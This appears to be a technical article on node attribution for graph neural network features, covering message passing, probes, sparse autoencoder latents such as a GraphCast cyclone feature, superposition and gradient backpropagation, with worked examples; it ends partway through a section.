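# Attributing Graph Neural Network Features to Nodes with Attention and Gradients

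## Graph neural networks, their features and the attribution question

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them, and each node has a vector of numbers describing it. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, and an atom's vector might hold its element and charge. In a weather model, the nodes are points on the globe, and their vectors describe temperature, wind and pressure. During training, the network develops internal quantities, called features, that nobody specified in advance. Some features track recognisable things, such as a nitro group or a tropical cyclone.

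Node attribution gives each input node a score to try to identify which nodes made a feature strongly present somewhere in a graph. The scores usually come from gradients, which measure how the feature would respond to small changes in the inputs, or from attention weights, the learned proportions in which some networks combine information from a node's neighbours.

### Message passing

Most graph neural networks work by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models were variants of this one scheme, and used it to predict 13 properties of small organic molecules. Every node $v$ holds a vector $h_v$, its embedding, which starts out from the node's input $x_v$. Each layer then computes a new embedding in two steps:

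$$m_v^{k} = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_k\left(h_v^{k-1}, h_u^{k-1}, e_{uv}\right), \qquad h_v^{k} = U_k\left(h_v^{k-1}, m_v^{k}\right)$$

The superscript indicates the layer, $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ describes the edge, for instance whether a bond is single or double. The message function $M_k$ produces one message per neighbour, and the update function $U_k$ combines the sum of these messages with the node's previous state. Training sets the parameters of both functions. Other designs replace the sum with a mean, a minimum or a maximum. Any operation works if its result doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours.

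A plain case is the mean. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, describe a layer that averages a node's embedding with those of its neighbours, multiplies by a learned matrix $W$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$h_v^{k} = \sigma\left(W \cdot \mathrm{mean}\left(\{h_v^{k-1}\} \cup \{h_u^{k-1} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

In a chain of three atoms, A–B–C, suppose A and B are carbon and C is nitrogen. Each atom's input is a single number, 1 for nitrogen and 0 for anything else, $W$ is 1, and $\sigma$ leaves positive numbers unchanged. After one layer, A holds 0, B holds 1/3 and C holds 1/2. After two layers, they hold 1/6, 5/18 and 5/12. The value at A now depends on the nitrogen atom, even though the two are not bonded.

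The nodes that can affect a given embedding make up its receptive field, which grows by one hop per layer. Bianchi (2026) states in *Reachability is not enough* that if no path of computation crosses more than $T$ edges, the output at a node is independent of every input more than $T$ hops away. Graph transformers don't have this limit because their global attention lets every node receive information from every other node within a single layer, as El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*.

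Even ordinary message passing can cover a large graph quickly if the graph has shortcuts. GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, passes messages over a mesh of 40,962 nodes. The mesh combines the edges of an icosahedron with those of its six successive subdivisions. Any mesh node can reach any other in at most fifteen hops: six to reach a corner of the original icosahedron, three to cross it and six to reach the destination. GraphCast has sixteen layers, so by the last layer every node's receptive field is the whole mesh and can't be used to rule out any node when attributing a feature.

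A node inside the receptive field may have almost no influence. Bianchi measures influence as the size of the gradient of a chosen number at $v$ with respect to the input at $u$, and finds the smallest radius around $v$ that contains, say, 90 per cent of the total. In a network that only averages over neighbours repeatedly, influence spreads like a random walk. On ordinary graphs most of it travels only about $\sqrt{T}$ hops in $T$ updates, so doubling the range takes roughly four times as many updates. Bianchi's analysis concerns model outputs, but a feature inside such a network depends on the same averaging.

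### One neuron, many activations

All nodes share the same learned functions. The matrix $W$ that processes atom A also processes atoms B and C, so the network computes the $k$-th entry of the embedding, neuron $k$, once at every node. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) point out in *MINAR* that a neuron therefore has several activations on a single graph, and that a full diagram of the computation would need a copy of the neuron for each node. On one GraphCast snapshot, each neuron in a given layer has 40,962 activations.

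We write $f_k(v)$ for the activation of feature $k$ at node $v$, a number that measures how strongly the feature is present there. In the simplest case, feature $k$ is a neuron and $f_k(v)$ is the $k$-th entry of $h_v$. Because several features can share one neuron (superposition), it is often better to define a feature as a direction in the embedding space. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) uses this definition, and $f_k(v)$ then measures how far $h_v$ points along that direction. Features can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. All three definitions give one number per node, so attribution can treat them alike.

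Some tasks need a single answer for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is mutagenic. For these tasks, the network pools its node embeddings into one vector and computes the answer from it. *The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes this pooling as typically a sum, a mean or a maximum. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that node-level tasks have no pooling step, so the final function acts on each node's vector directly. A pooled feature is the result of pooling a feature's activations across nodes, such as the sum of $f_k(v)$ over all nodes.

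### The target decides the question

Gradient-based attribution needs a single number to explain. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, make the point for weather models, whose output is a whole field: one has to pick one element of it, or reduce several to one by a sum or a mean. For a feature in a graph network the candidates are

- the activation at one node, $f_k(v)$;
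- the pooled activation over the graph;
- an output of the model, such as the score for a class.

These give different answers even in the three-atom chain. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the inputs at A, B and C. Working through the two rounds of averaging gives A's activation as

$$f(A) = \tfrac{5}{12}a + \tfrac{5}{12}b + \tfrac{1}{6}c$$

while the sum over all three atoms is $\tfrac{31}{36}a + \tfrac{46}{36}b + \tfrac{31}{36}c$. For the activation at A, a change at B matters exactly as much as a change at A itself. For the pooled activation B matters most, simply because it sits in the middle and feeds both ends. Pool by maximum instead, and the pooled value is just the activation at C, the largest of the three; A's input then counts least. If the target is a class score, everything further depends on how the last part of the network uses the pooled feature, and if it gives the feature no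 weight, no node matters through it at all.

Pooling also loses information that a node-level target keeps. In *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025) observe that first derivatives give a sensitivity for each pair of receiving and sending nodes when there is an output at every node. With a single graph-level output, first derivatives give only one sensitivity per node, and recovering information about pairs requires second derivatives. The activation at a node is therefore a better target than the pooled value for explaining why a feature is active there.

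### Three pictures that look alike

Papers in this field often show graphs with coloured nodes, but the colours can mean different things. For example, a feature may be active at a carbon atom because there is a nitro group two bonds away. An activation map, which colours each node by $f_k(v)$, highlights the carbon, while a node attribution for that activation should highlight the nitro group. Neither shows whether the feature affects the prediction.

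Relational features of this kind do occur. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) searched for logical descriptions of individual neurons, using building blocks such as "next to a node of type X". In a network that classified Reddit threads, where nodes are users, they found a neuron that appeared to fire for users more than one hop from a user who had received many replies. Whether a user fits this description depends on the nodes around them, so a map of where the neuron fires leaves out much of why it fires. They also found neurons that matched a concept well but contributed little to any prediction.

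In their pictures, Xuanyuan and colleagues colour each node by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the class score with respect to the pooled neuron. That gradient is one number for the whole graph, so the picture is a rescaled activation map. Its overall sign and brightness reflect the effect on the class, but the pattern across nodes shows only where the neuron fires. The picture doesn't trace the activation back to the inputs. In *Concept Graph Convolutions*, Magister and Liò (2026) object more generally that explanations built from embeddings after message passing leave the message passing itself unexplained.

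*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) gives two of the three pictures for a feature in GraphCast, showing where it is active and how it affects the output. The feature, in the eighth layer, was active around tropical cyclones in all major ocean basins. As a detector of labelled cyclones, it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, with 1 as perfect) of 0.48, against 0.01 for the best single neuron. MacMillan and Ouellette then multiplied the feature by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Larger factors produced stronger storms and smaller ones weaker storms, though at 1.5 the storm grew unphysically. They leave the third picture, which input fields activate the feature, to later work. They warn that a feature active around hurricanes might only be thresholding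 vorticity at mid-latitudes; the activation map would look much the same in that case.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The question "Which nodes caused this activation?" is still ambiguous. It can refer to sensitivity, which is how much the activation would change if a node's input changed slightly, or to contribution, which is how much of the activation's present value a node supplied. The two differ completely in the three-atom chain.

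| | A (carbon) | B (carbon) | C (nitrogen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Activation after two layers | 1/6 | 5/18 | 5/12 |
| Sensitivity of A's activation to this node | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 |
| Contribution of this node to A's activation | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

All of A's activation came from C, yet that activation is less sensitive to C than to either of the other atoms. Both rows are correct. The contribution row depends on the reference, here a molecule with zeros everywhere, and a different reference would give different shares.

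*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks in geoscience, notes that a sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, whereas a contribution is measured in units of output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model of future capital from two investments, $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. An extra euro adds more to future capital if it goes into the second investment. But if an investor put 100,000 euros into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final sum and the second for 10,000.

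Gradients alone therefore answer the question only in its first reading. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that sensitivity analysis explains a variation of the function, not its value. Decomposition methods explain the value, and *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) frames their question as what made the function reach that value rather than zero. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) rejects gradients for deciding which input influenced a particular neuron. That seems too strong in practice, since several contribution methods are built from gradients, but it holds for the bare gradient. Gradients are also awkward for discrete inputs like atom types, which can't change by small amounts. For these inputs, Bianchi substitutes another permitted value and records how much the target changes.

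### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it matches what an expert would expect. Readers can easily confuse the two because plausibility is usually the one they can check. For example, nitro groups are known mutagens, so if a network classes a molecule as mutagenic and the attribution highlights a nitro group, a chemist will be satisfied even if the network relied on something that tends to accompany the group. Higgs and colleagues warn that an explanation can fit a scientist's prior understanding and still fail to reflect the model's decision process.

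The reverse mistake is to reject an explanation because it looks wrong. Higgs and colleagues trained a small, ordinary neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that is a standard chaotic test case in meteorology. Because the equations are known, they could work out the sensitivities and contributions to expect if the network had learned the physics. The forecasts explained 99.99 per cent of the variance, yet the network's sensitivities and attributions could differ most from the physical ones where it forecast best. An attribution that looks physically wrong may therefore describe the model accurately. The experiment explained the network's outputs and involved no graph, but the same mistake is possible with a cyclone feature whose attribution falls a thousand kilometres from the storm.

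### From outputs to features

Most published attribution methods explain outputs. Ancona and colleagues define attribution for a chosen target neuron and add that in classification this is usually the output neuron of the correct class. Pertl and colleagues describe a similar focus in the literature on graph networks, where most work is about which nodes or edges mattered and little is about the features the network formed internally.

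Gradient methods need little change to explain a feature instead of a class score. One runs the network up to the layer that holds the feature and differentiates $f_k(v)$, rather than the class score, with respect to the inputs. Because this leaves out the later layers, the scores don't show whether the feature matters to the prediction. The receptive field also shrinks to the hops available by that layer, which for the GraphCast cyclone feature is at most eight across the mesh, compared with sixteen for the full network. Evidence that a method explains class scores well is not enough to show that it explains features well. Researchers can test an explanation of the class score by deleting the highest-scoring nodes and checking whether the class score falls, but to test an explanation of the feature they have to measure the change in $f_k(v)$.

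## Finding features and mapping where they are active

Before measuring a change in $f_k(v)$, one has to define feature $k$. An attribution method works on any number inside the network, even one that represents nothing in particular, so a poorly chosen feature leads to a poor explanation even when the method is good. Researchers have defined features in graph networks in three ways: as a single neuron, as a direction fitted to labelled examples, or as a latent of a trained sparse autoencoder, which is an entry in its learned dictionary.

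### Single neurons

A neuron needs no extra training, because its activations are already entries of the node embeddings. The work lies in finding out what the neuron responds to, and Xuanyuan and colleagues made an early systematic attempt in 2022. They defined a concept as a rule that marks every node as inside or outside it, such as "is an oxygen atom" or "is next to a carbon atom". A threshold on the neuron's activation marks nodes in the same way. If $A$ is the set of nodes where the neuron exceeds its threshold, and $C$ is the set that the concept marks, the score on one graph is

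$$\frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|} \cdot \frac{\sum_{v \in A \cap C} f_k(v)}{\sum_v f_k(v)}$$

The first factor is the number of atoms in both sets divided by the number in either, and the second is the share of the neuron's activation that falls on the atoms in both. Suppose a neuron fires at four atoms, a concept applies to five, and three atoms belong to both sets. The first factor is 3/6. If those three atoms hold 90 per cent of the activation, the score is 0.45. Xuanyuan and colleagues averaged this score over a dataset and searched for the best concept for each neuron. They built concepts by joining simple rules with "and", "or" and "not", and kept the ten best candidates after each round.

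The search covered small networks, most with three layers, that classified whole graphs. In the network for MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled as mutagenic or not, one neuron responded to nitro groups, another to carbon rings, and a third to any part of the molecule that was neither. In a network that sorted film-collaboration graphs into action and romance, almost every active neuron responded to a node's number of neighbours, and many reached a perfect score of 1. One neuron fired at nodes with at most seven neighbours and counted towards action, while another fired at nodes with at most five and counted towards romance.

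Good matches were less common among the neurons that mattered most to the predictions, which scored around 0.5 on MUTAG and the Reddit data. Neurons also fitted the concepts less well in a MUTAG network trained for 400 epochs than in one trained for 100, though both networks had the same test accuracy. The MUTAG network had at least three neurons that detected nitro groups. Xuanyuan and colleagues found that such duplicates made deleting a neuron a poor way to measure its importance. An attribution for one of these neurons would explain only one copy of the detector.

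Single neurons are harder to name in a large model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026) mapped individual neurons of a smaller GraphCast with 10,242 mesh nodes. Neuron 360 had a paired positive and negative pattern around mid-latitude troughs of low pressure, but it was often strongly active over most of Africa too. They also used principal component analysis to find directions, which are the combinations of neurons that vary most within a chosen region. Neuron 464 contributed heavily to both a direction that followed troughs and one that followed humidity.

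### Directions from linear probes

When a concept is spread over many neurons, a linear probe can collect it. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label at each node from the node's embedding:

$$p(v) = \mathrm{logistic}(w \cdot h_v + b)$$

Training sets $w$ and $b$. The vector $w$, scaled to length one, is the feature's direction, and $f(v) = w \cdot h_v$ is its activation at node $v$. The offset $b$ shifts the probe's output equally for every node, so it affects neither the direction nor the gradients. The probe is linear because a more complex classifier might infer something the network never uses, as *Do graph neural network states contain graph properties?* (2024) notes.

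A probe can only find concepts for which someone has labels, and it can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) studied SynFlowNet, a network that assembles molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and documented reactions and is rewarded for drug-likeness. Linear probes on its embeddings predicted drug-likeness with an $R^2$ of 0.586, where 1 is perfect, but the same probes on an untrained network of identical design reached 0.581. Training improved the score by at most 0.036 on any of the eleven properties they tested.

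The three-atom chain shows why this happens. The layers in that example only took averages, yet each atom's result reflected how close it was to the nitrogen. A neat map of a probe direction may therefore show only what message passing does to any input.

### Sparse autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, because it learns its dictionary of directions from the embeddings alone. MacMillan and Ouellette used the TopK version for GraphCast:

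$$z(v) = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h_v - b)\right), \qquad \hat{h}_v = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z(v) + b$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ gives every latent a score at node $v$. TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one latent's direction in embedding space. The weighted sum of these columns plus the offset $b$ should approximate the original embedding. The activation of feature $k$ at node $v$ is $f_k(v) = z_k(v)$.

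With $K = 2$ and scores of 3.1, 0.2, 2.4 and −1.0, the code is 3.1, 0, 2.4, 0. The second latent had a positive score but was set to zero because two others scored higher. A zero on the map can therefore mean that other latents were stronger at that node. This cut-off also matters when differentiating a latent.

Training minimises the squared difference between $h_v$ and $\hat{h}_v$. Some latents tend to drop out of the top $K$ and never return. MacMillan and Ouellette counted a latent as dead after it had been absent for five million embeddings, and added a second loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

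### The cyclone feature in GraphCast

GraphCast's node embeddings have 512 entries. MacMillan and Ouellette ran the model for one forecast step on each six-hourly weather snapshot from 1979 to 2019, which gave 2.39 billion embeddings per layer across the 40,962 mesh nodes. They focused on layer 8 of 16 and tried dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 latents. Their main results come from an autoencoder with 4,096 latents, 32 of which are active at each node.

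To find a cyclone feature, the researchers projected crowdsourced outlines of tropical cyclones from 2019 to 2021 onto the mesh. They fitted a separate probe to each latent, using that latent's activation as the only input. The classes are imbalanced, with about 10,000 nodes outside a cyclone for every node inside one. Latent 3243 did best, with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best neuron.

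The latents' advantage over neurons depends on the phenomenon. For atmospheric rivers, long bands of concentrated water vapour, the best neuron scored 0.30, beating one of the autoencoders. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest this is because atmospheric rivers correlate so strongly with the air's vapour content. For atmospheric blocking, in which a pressure pattern stalls and blocks the movement of weather systems, no latent scored above 0.1. The dictionaries with 2,048 and 4,096 latents did best on cyclones, perhaps because larger dictionaries divide cyclones among several regional latents.

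Some latents tracked things that GraphCast never receives as input. One followed the extent of Arctic sea ice through the year, and another did the same for Antarctic sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette think the model infers the ice from the weather, but they report only a correlation. A latent that responded to seasonal cold over polar seas would produce a similar map.

The maps of latent 3243 follow individual storms, including Hurricane Ida as it made landfall in 2021. They show where the eighth-layer embeddings contain the cyclone direction, but not which earlier nodes contributed to it. Those nodes can be up to eight mesh hops away, and the longest mesh edges span thousands of kilometres. Low pressure at the node or moist air some distance away could have activated the latent, and the map would look the same in either case. The autoencoder also doesn't cover the embeddings that GraphCast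 keeps for its 327,660 mesh edges, which carry information from layer to layer as the node embeddings do. MacMillan and Ouellette left them out, noting that edge embeddings would have needed about ten times the storage.

In a forecasting model, a feature may be active where a storm will be rather than where it is now. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders at each of GraphCast's sixteen layers and picked the latent in each that best matched the current positions of cyclones. They compared the same activations with the storms' positions six hours later. The latents matched the current positions at least as well as the later ones up to layer 7, and matched the later ones better from layer 8 onwards. A map that is slightly ahead of the storm may therefore be correct, and an attribution for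 it should be checked against the forecast as well as the current weather.

### Grid-locked features and the untrained GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette found some latents in the GraphCast dictionary whose average activation follows the structure of the mesh instead of the weather. The pattern reflects the extra, longer edges of nodes that belong to the coarser meshes. They called these latents grid-locked and described them as spurious and potentially undesirable, but left open whether they harm the forecasts.

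Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, tested this on the same autoencoder. They rotated the input weather around the globe by five different angles and checked whether each latent's activation moved with the weather or stayed on the same mesh nodes. Six latents were grid-locked, staying on the same nodes under every rotation. Setting one of these to zero throughout a 48-hour forecast raised the global error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface by 1.5 metres, or 19 per cent. Removing another latent with similar coverage changed almost nothing. Many of the grid-locked latents mattered less than the first, especially those active at fewer nodes, but the result shows that a feature with no meteorological meaning can matter a great deal to the forecast. Such a latent is an odd target for attribution because it fires at the same nodes whatever the weather,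 so ranking weather inputs would explain little about it.

Trained and untrained models can share features too. MacMillan and Ouellette trained an autoencoder on a version of GraphCast with random weights and again found latents with daily and seasonal cycles. Those cycles come from the data, so finding them in a latent is not evidence that the model learned anything. The twenty most active latents in the random model mostly covered fixed regions of the globe, while those in the trained model looked much more like weather. This comparison was made by eye, so it is weaker evidence for the cyclone latent than the F1 scores are.

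### Steering storms

Scaling a latent shows whether the later layers use it. MacMillan and Ouellette first set aside the autoencoder's reconstruction error, $h_v - \hat{h}_v$, then multiplied one latent by $1 + \gamma$, decoded, and added the error back. All the other terms cancel, which leaves

$$h_v' = h_v + \gamma\, z_k(v)\, d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the latent's decoder column. The change acts only where the latent is active, and in proportion to its activation.

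Hurricane Ida roughly kept its path and died away over land as the factor strengthened or weakened it, except at the largest setting. The altered forecasts also largely respected conservation of mass and hydrostatic balance, in which vertical pressure differences support the weight of the air. For moderate factors, the winds around the eye still matched the pressure gradient. These results are good evidence that the latent affects storm strength in a coherent way. However, MacMillan and Ouellette caution that later layers may have corrected a crude intervention, in which case the realistic winds are evidence about the model's robustness more than about the latent.

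In forecasts of seven rapidly intensifying storms, Gu and Last reduced a convection latent to its normal level for storm-free days, which lowered the storms' deepening by a median of 2.5 hPa. Reducing a latent for low-level vorticity, the spin of the air near the surface, lowered it by 3.0 hPa. They added comparison latents that fire equally often worldwide, and reducing these lowered the deepening by less than 0.1 hPa. The contrast is weaker than it looks because, inside the storms, the comparison latents fired at only about 2 per cent of the level of the convection group, so there was little to remove.

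In another run, for Hurricane Ida, Gu and Last doubled groups of convection or vorticity latents at every forecast step, and by 48 hours the cyclone latent had risen by up to 65 per cent. This is closer to testing what drives the cyclone latent, but it doesn't identify any nodes. The doubled latents are in the same layer as the cyclone latent, and GraphCast uses each forecast as the next input, so the cyclone latent could have risen as it would for any stronger storm in the input.

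### Whether the same latents come back

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so a second training run can produce a different dictionary. In the five layer-8 autoencoders that Liu and colleagues trained, the best cyclone latent had a different index each time, and its typical overlap with the storms ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. In the best run, the second-best latent was far behind, with an overlap of 0.203, but in another run the gap between the top two was only 0.027. The "cyclone feature of GraphCast" therefore depends partly on which autoencoder is used to find it.

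The molecular dictionaries of A S and colleagues were even less stable. The researchers matched each latent to the one with the closest direction in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.237, where 1 means identical directions, compared with 0.214 for random dictionaries. Fewer than 3 per cent of the latents had a match above 0.5.

Autoencoders may learn more stable structure than these matches suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that, across several models and autoencoder designs, latents that do not recur individually still lie in the same low-dimensional regions of the embedding space from run to run, though each autoencoder divides those regions differently. The latents that do recur carry most of the information relevant to predictions. A sensible precaution for attribution is to repeat the explanation with latents from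 several autoencoders and check whether the same nodes rank highest.

### Fluid simulators

Hu and Liu (2025), in *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to MeshGraphNets, a graph network that stands in for slow simulations of fluid flow. The test case was flow around a cylinder, with nodes at the points of a two-dimensional mesh. After nine rounds of message passing, each node has an embedding of 128 numbers, which their autoencoder expanded to 1,024 latents. It had no TopK step. A penalty on the sum of the activations kept most of them small or zero:

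$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{h} - h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The number of active latents can then vary from node to node, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

Hu and Liu mapped three single latents over time and found that each remained active only in its own part of the flow. They also ran a numerical test on a group of latents. They selected the latents with the largest variance, used their activations to rank the nodes, and compared the top nodes with the tenth of the mesh that had the strongest vorticity. This gave an F1 of 0.60. Ranking nodes by the length of the original embedding, which needs no autoencoder, gave 0.55, and principal components gave 0.49. Selecting latents by entropy instead of variance also gave 0.55, so the advantage depends on the selection method. Because the test scores the latents together, it can't confirm that any one of them represents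 a vortex. It also doesn't explain why a latent is active in the wake, since the embedding there may depend on nodes up to nine edges away.

### Latents trained after pooling

In the weather and fluid studies, the autoencoder took one embedding per node as input, so each latent has a value at every node and can be mapped. A S and colleagues trained their autoencoder on SynFlowNet embeddings that the network had already pooled over the atoms, so each latent has one value per molecule. Their dictionary has 1,024 latents, of which 64 are active on average.

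The latents can still be specific. In one run, separate latents responded to iodine, chlorine, bromine and fluorine. For each latent, the 30 molecules that activated it most all contained its halogen, compared with at most 17 per cent of the molecules where it was inactive. But the chlorine latent's value for a molecule with two chlorine atoms doesn't show whether one or both atoms mattered, or whether the network relied on the carbon next to them.

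A partial map is available if the pooling is a sum. Before the sparsity step, a latent's score is linear in the pooled embedding. With $e_k$ as row $k$ of the encoder matrix,

$$e_k \cdot \sum_v h_v = \sum_v e_k \cdot h_v$$

so each atom's final embedding has a definite share, apart from the constant offset. These are shares of final embeddings, though, which message passing has already mixed. To reach the input atoms, one has to carry the attribution back through the layers.

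A S and colleagues computed gradient-based scores for input atoms, but they did so for a model output, the network's decision to stop building the molecule. Nobody can now compute such scores for this network's latents, because its trained weights no longer exist and only the pooled embeddings remain. One latent would have been hard to attribute even with the weights, because it fires for molecules that lack a benzene ring, and no atom in such a molecule is the obvious one to highlight.

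### Superposition in graph networks

Sparse autoencoders are popular because neurons and directions often carry several concepts at once. Pertl and colleagues studied this superposition in small graph networks whose tasks they fully controlled. In one task, each graph contained a mix of triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons joined by short paths. Each node's only input was its number of neighbours. The network had to give one label to graphs with both a triangle and a hexagon, and another to graphs with both a square and a pentagon. It could solve the task only by using message passing to build shape detectors.

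GCN, GIN and GAT are three standard designs. GCN takes a weighted average over neighbours, GIN adds them up and passes the sum through a small network, and GAT weights them by attention. Pertl and colleagues trained 250 networks of each type, with three layers and 16 neurons per layer, which is more than enough for four separate shape directions. For each shape, they fitted a probe at the nodes to detect whether a node was inside that shape, such as a triangle. They then counted how often two of the probe directions had an absolute cosine above 0.9, meaning they were almost parallel. They did the same for whole graphs after pooling.

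| Network and pooling | At least one near-parallel pair, nodes | All pairs near-parallel, nodes | At least one near-parallel pair, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, mean | 87.8% | 15.1% | 44.9% |
| GCN, max | 78.8% | 6.7% | 20.2% |
| GIN, mean | 44.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| GIN, max | 41.2% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| GAT, mean | 64.1% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GAT, max | 63.0% | 0.7% | 12.2% |

Triangles usually paired with squares, and pentagons with hexagons. Pertl and colleagues trace this to message passing itself. A network detects a cycle through walks that leave a node and return to it, and cycles of similar length share many short walks.

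They also argue that max pooling reduces this sharing of neurons. If triangles and hexagons used one neuron, the maximum would keep the larger activation and hide the other, so the network couldn't tell whether both shapes were present. The node-level figures clearly support this for GCN. For GIN and GAT, the share of networks with at least one near-parallel pair fell by only one to three points at the nodes, which could be chance with 250 runs. After pooling, that share rose.

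Max pooling was also useful in a second task, where it aligned features more closely with single neurons. Its gradient goes to the largest activations, which then grow further during training. A single neuron is therefore a more reasonable choice of feature in a network with max pooling than in one that averages.

The second task also tested the effect of width. The graphs were chains of 20 nodes, with 16 possible node types, and the network had to identify which types appeared on two adjacent nodes. Pertl and colleagues measured crowding as the number of features divided by the number of directions they effectively occupy. Four features score 1 if they are all at right angles to one another, and 2 if they form two pairs that each share a direction. As the last layer widened, crowding fell, rose again near a width of 16, and then fell without rising again. At large widths the pooled features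 were almost ideally separated, but features at the nodes often overlapped at least as much as random directions would. Extra width therefore helps node maps less than it helps the final prediction.

Attribution inherits this mixing. Suppose that an embedding is the sum of a triangle direction with strength $s_1$ and a square direction with strength $s_2$, and that the two directions have a cosine of 0.9. Reading the embedding along the triangle direction gives

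$$f(v) = s_1(v) + 0.9\, s_2(v), \qquad \frac{\partial f(v)}{\partial x_u} = \frac{\partial s_1(v)}{\partial x_u} + 0.9\, \frac{\partial s_2(v)}{\partial x_u}$$

At a node inside a square but no triangle ($s_1 = 0$, $s_2 = 1$), the feature labeled "triangle" has an activation of 0.9. A faithful attribution would highlight the square, and someone who trusted the label would conclude that the attribution method had failed, when in fact the label is wrong. At a node where both shapes are present, their scores would add up, and the picture would not show them separately.

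Sparse autoencoders reduce this problem but can split one concept across several latents. Liu and colleagues found that a cyclone's position and the shape of its pressure field each relate to several latents, and that the two share only some of them. Even a correct attribution for the leading latent would therefore explain only part of what GraphCast represents about the storm. Attributing the sum of several latents would cover more of it, but the map would again mix in whatever else those latents respond to.

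## Gradients of a feature with respect to nodes

The gradient of $f_k(v)$ with respect to a node's input $x_u$ gives the rate at which the activation changes as each entry of $x_u$ changes. It takes little computation, since the software that trains a network already calculates gradients of the same kind. The hard parts are turning the numbers at each node into one score and recognising when a node with a zero gradient can still be relevant.

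### The chain rule through the layers

Take an averaging layer and write it in two steps:

$$z_v^{l} = W^{l} \sum_u P_{vu}\, h_u^{l-1}, \qquad h_v^{l} = \sigma(z_v^{l})$$

Here $P_{vu}$ is the weight that node $v$ gives to node $u$'s embedding. It is zero unless the two are neighbours or the same node, and $h_u^0$ is the input $x_u$. The derivative of one layer is

$$\frac{\partial h_v^{l}}{\partial h_u^{l-1}} = P_{vu}\, D_v^{l}\, W^{l}$$

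where $D_v^{l}$ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of $\sigma$ at node $v$. For a ReLU, the common nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero, each slope is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off.

With two layers, $u$ can affect $v$ through any intermediate node $m$, so the chain rule adds up all of these routes:

$$\frac{\partial h_v^{2}}{\partial x_u} = \sum_m P_{vm} P_{mu}\, D_v^{2} W^{2} D_m^{1} W^{1}$$

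This matrix is the Jacobian between the two nodes. Multiplying it on the left by the feature's direction $w_k$ gives the gradient of $f_k(v)$. The sum has to include every route. Xie and Lu (2019), in *Interpreting and Understanding Graph Convolutional Neural Network using Gradient-based Attribution Method*, point out that a neighbour's input can reach the central node by staying at the neighbour for one layer, by moving to the central node immediately, or by passing through a neighbour the two nodes share.

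Software doesn't list the routes. It starts with $w_k$ at node $v$ and zeros at all other nodes, then works backwards:

$$g_u^{l-1} = \sum_m P_{mu}\, (W^{l})^{\top} D_m^{l}\, g_m^{l}$$

After the last step, $g_u^0$ is the gradient for node $u$. One backward pass computes the gradients for all input nodes, but for only one target. Explaining a GraphCast feature separately at every mesh node would therefore take 40,962 passes per weather snapshot.

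### A worked example

This example reuses the three-atom chain, relabelled a–b–c, without the nonlinearity and with inputs 0, 3 and 6. The node values are 1.5, 3 and 4.5 after one layer, and 2.25, 3 and 3.75 after two. The target is the feature at a after two layers, 2.25.

The backward pass starts with a gradient of 1 at node a. Because a's final value is the average of a's and b's values in the previous layer, one step back gives 1/2 at a, 1/2 at b and 0 at c. In the next step, the half at a is split equally between a and b, and the half at b is split equally among all three nodes. This gives 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12 at each of a and b, and 1/6 at c.

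| | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 3 | 6 | |
| Gradient | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 2.25 |

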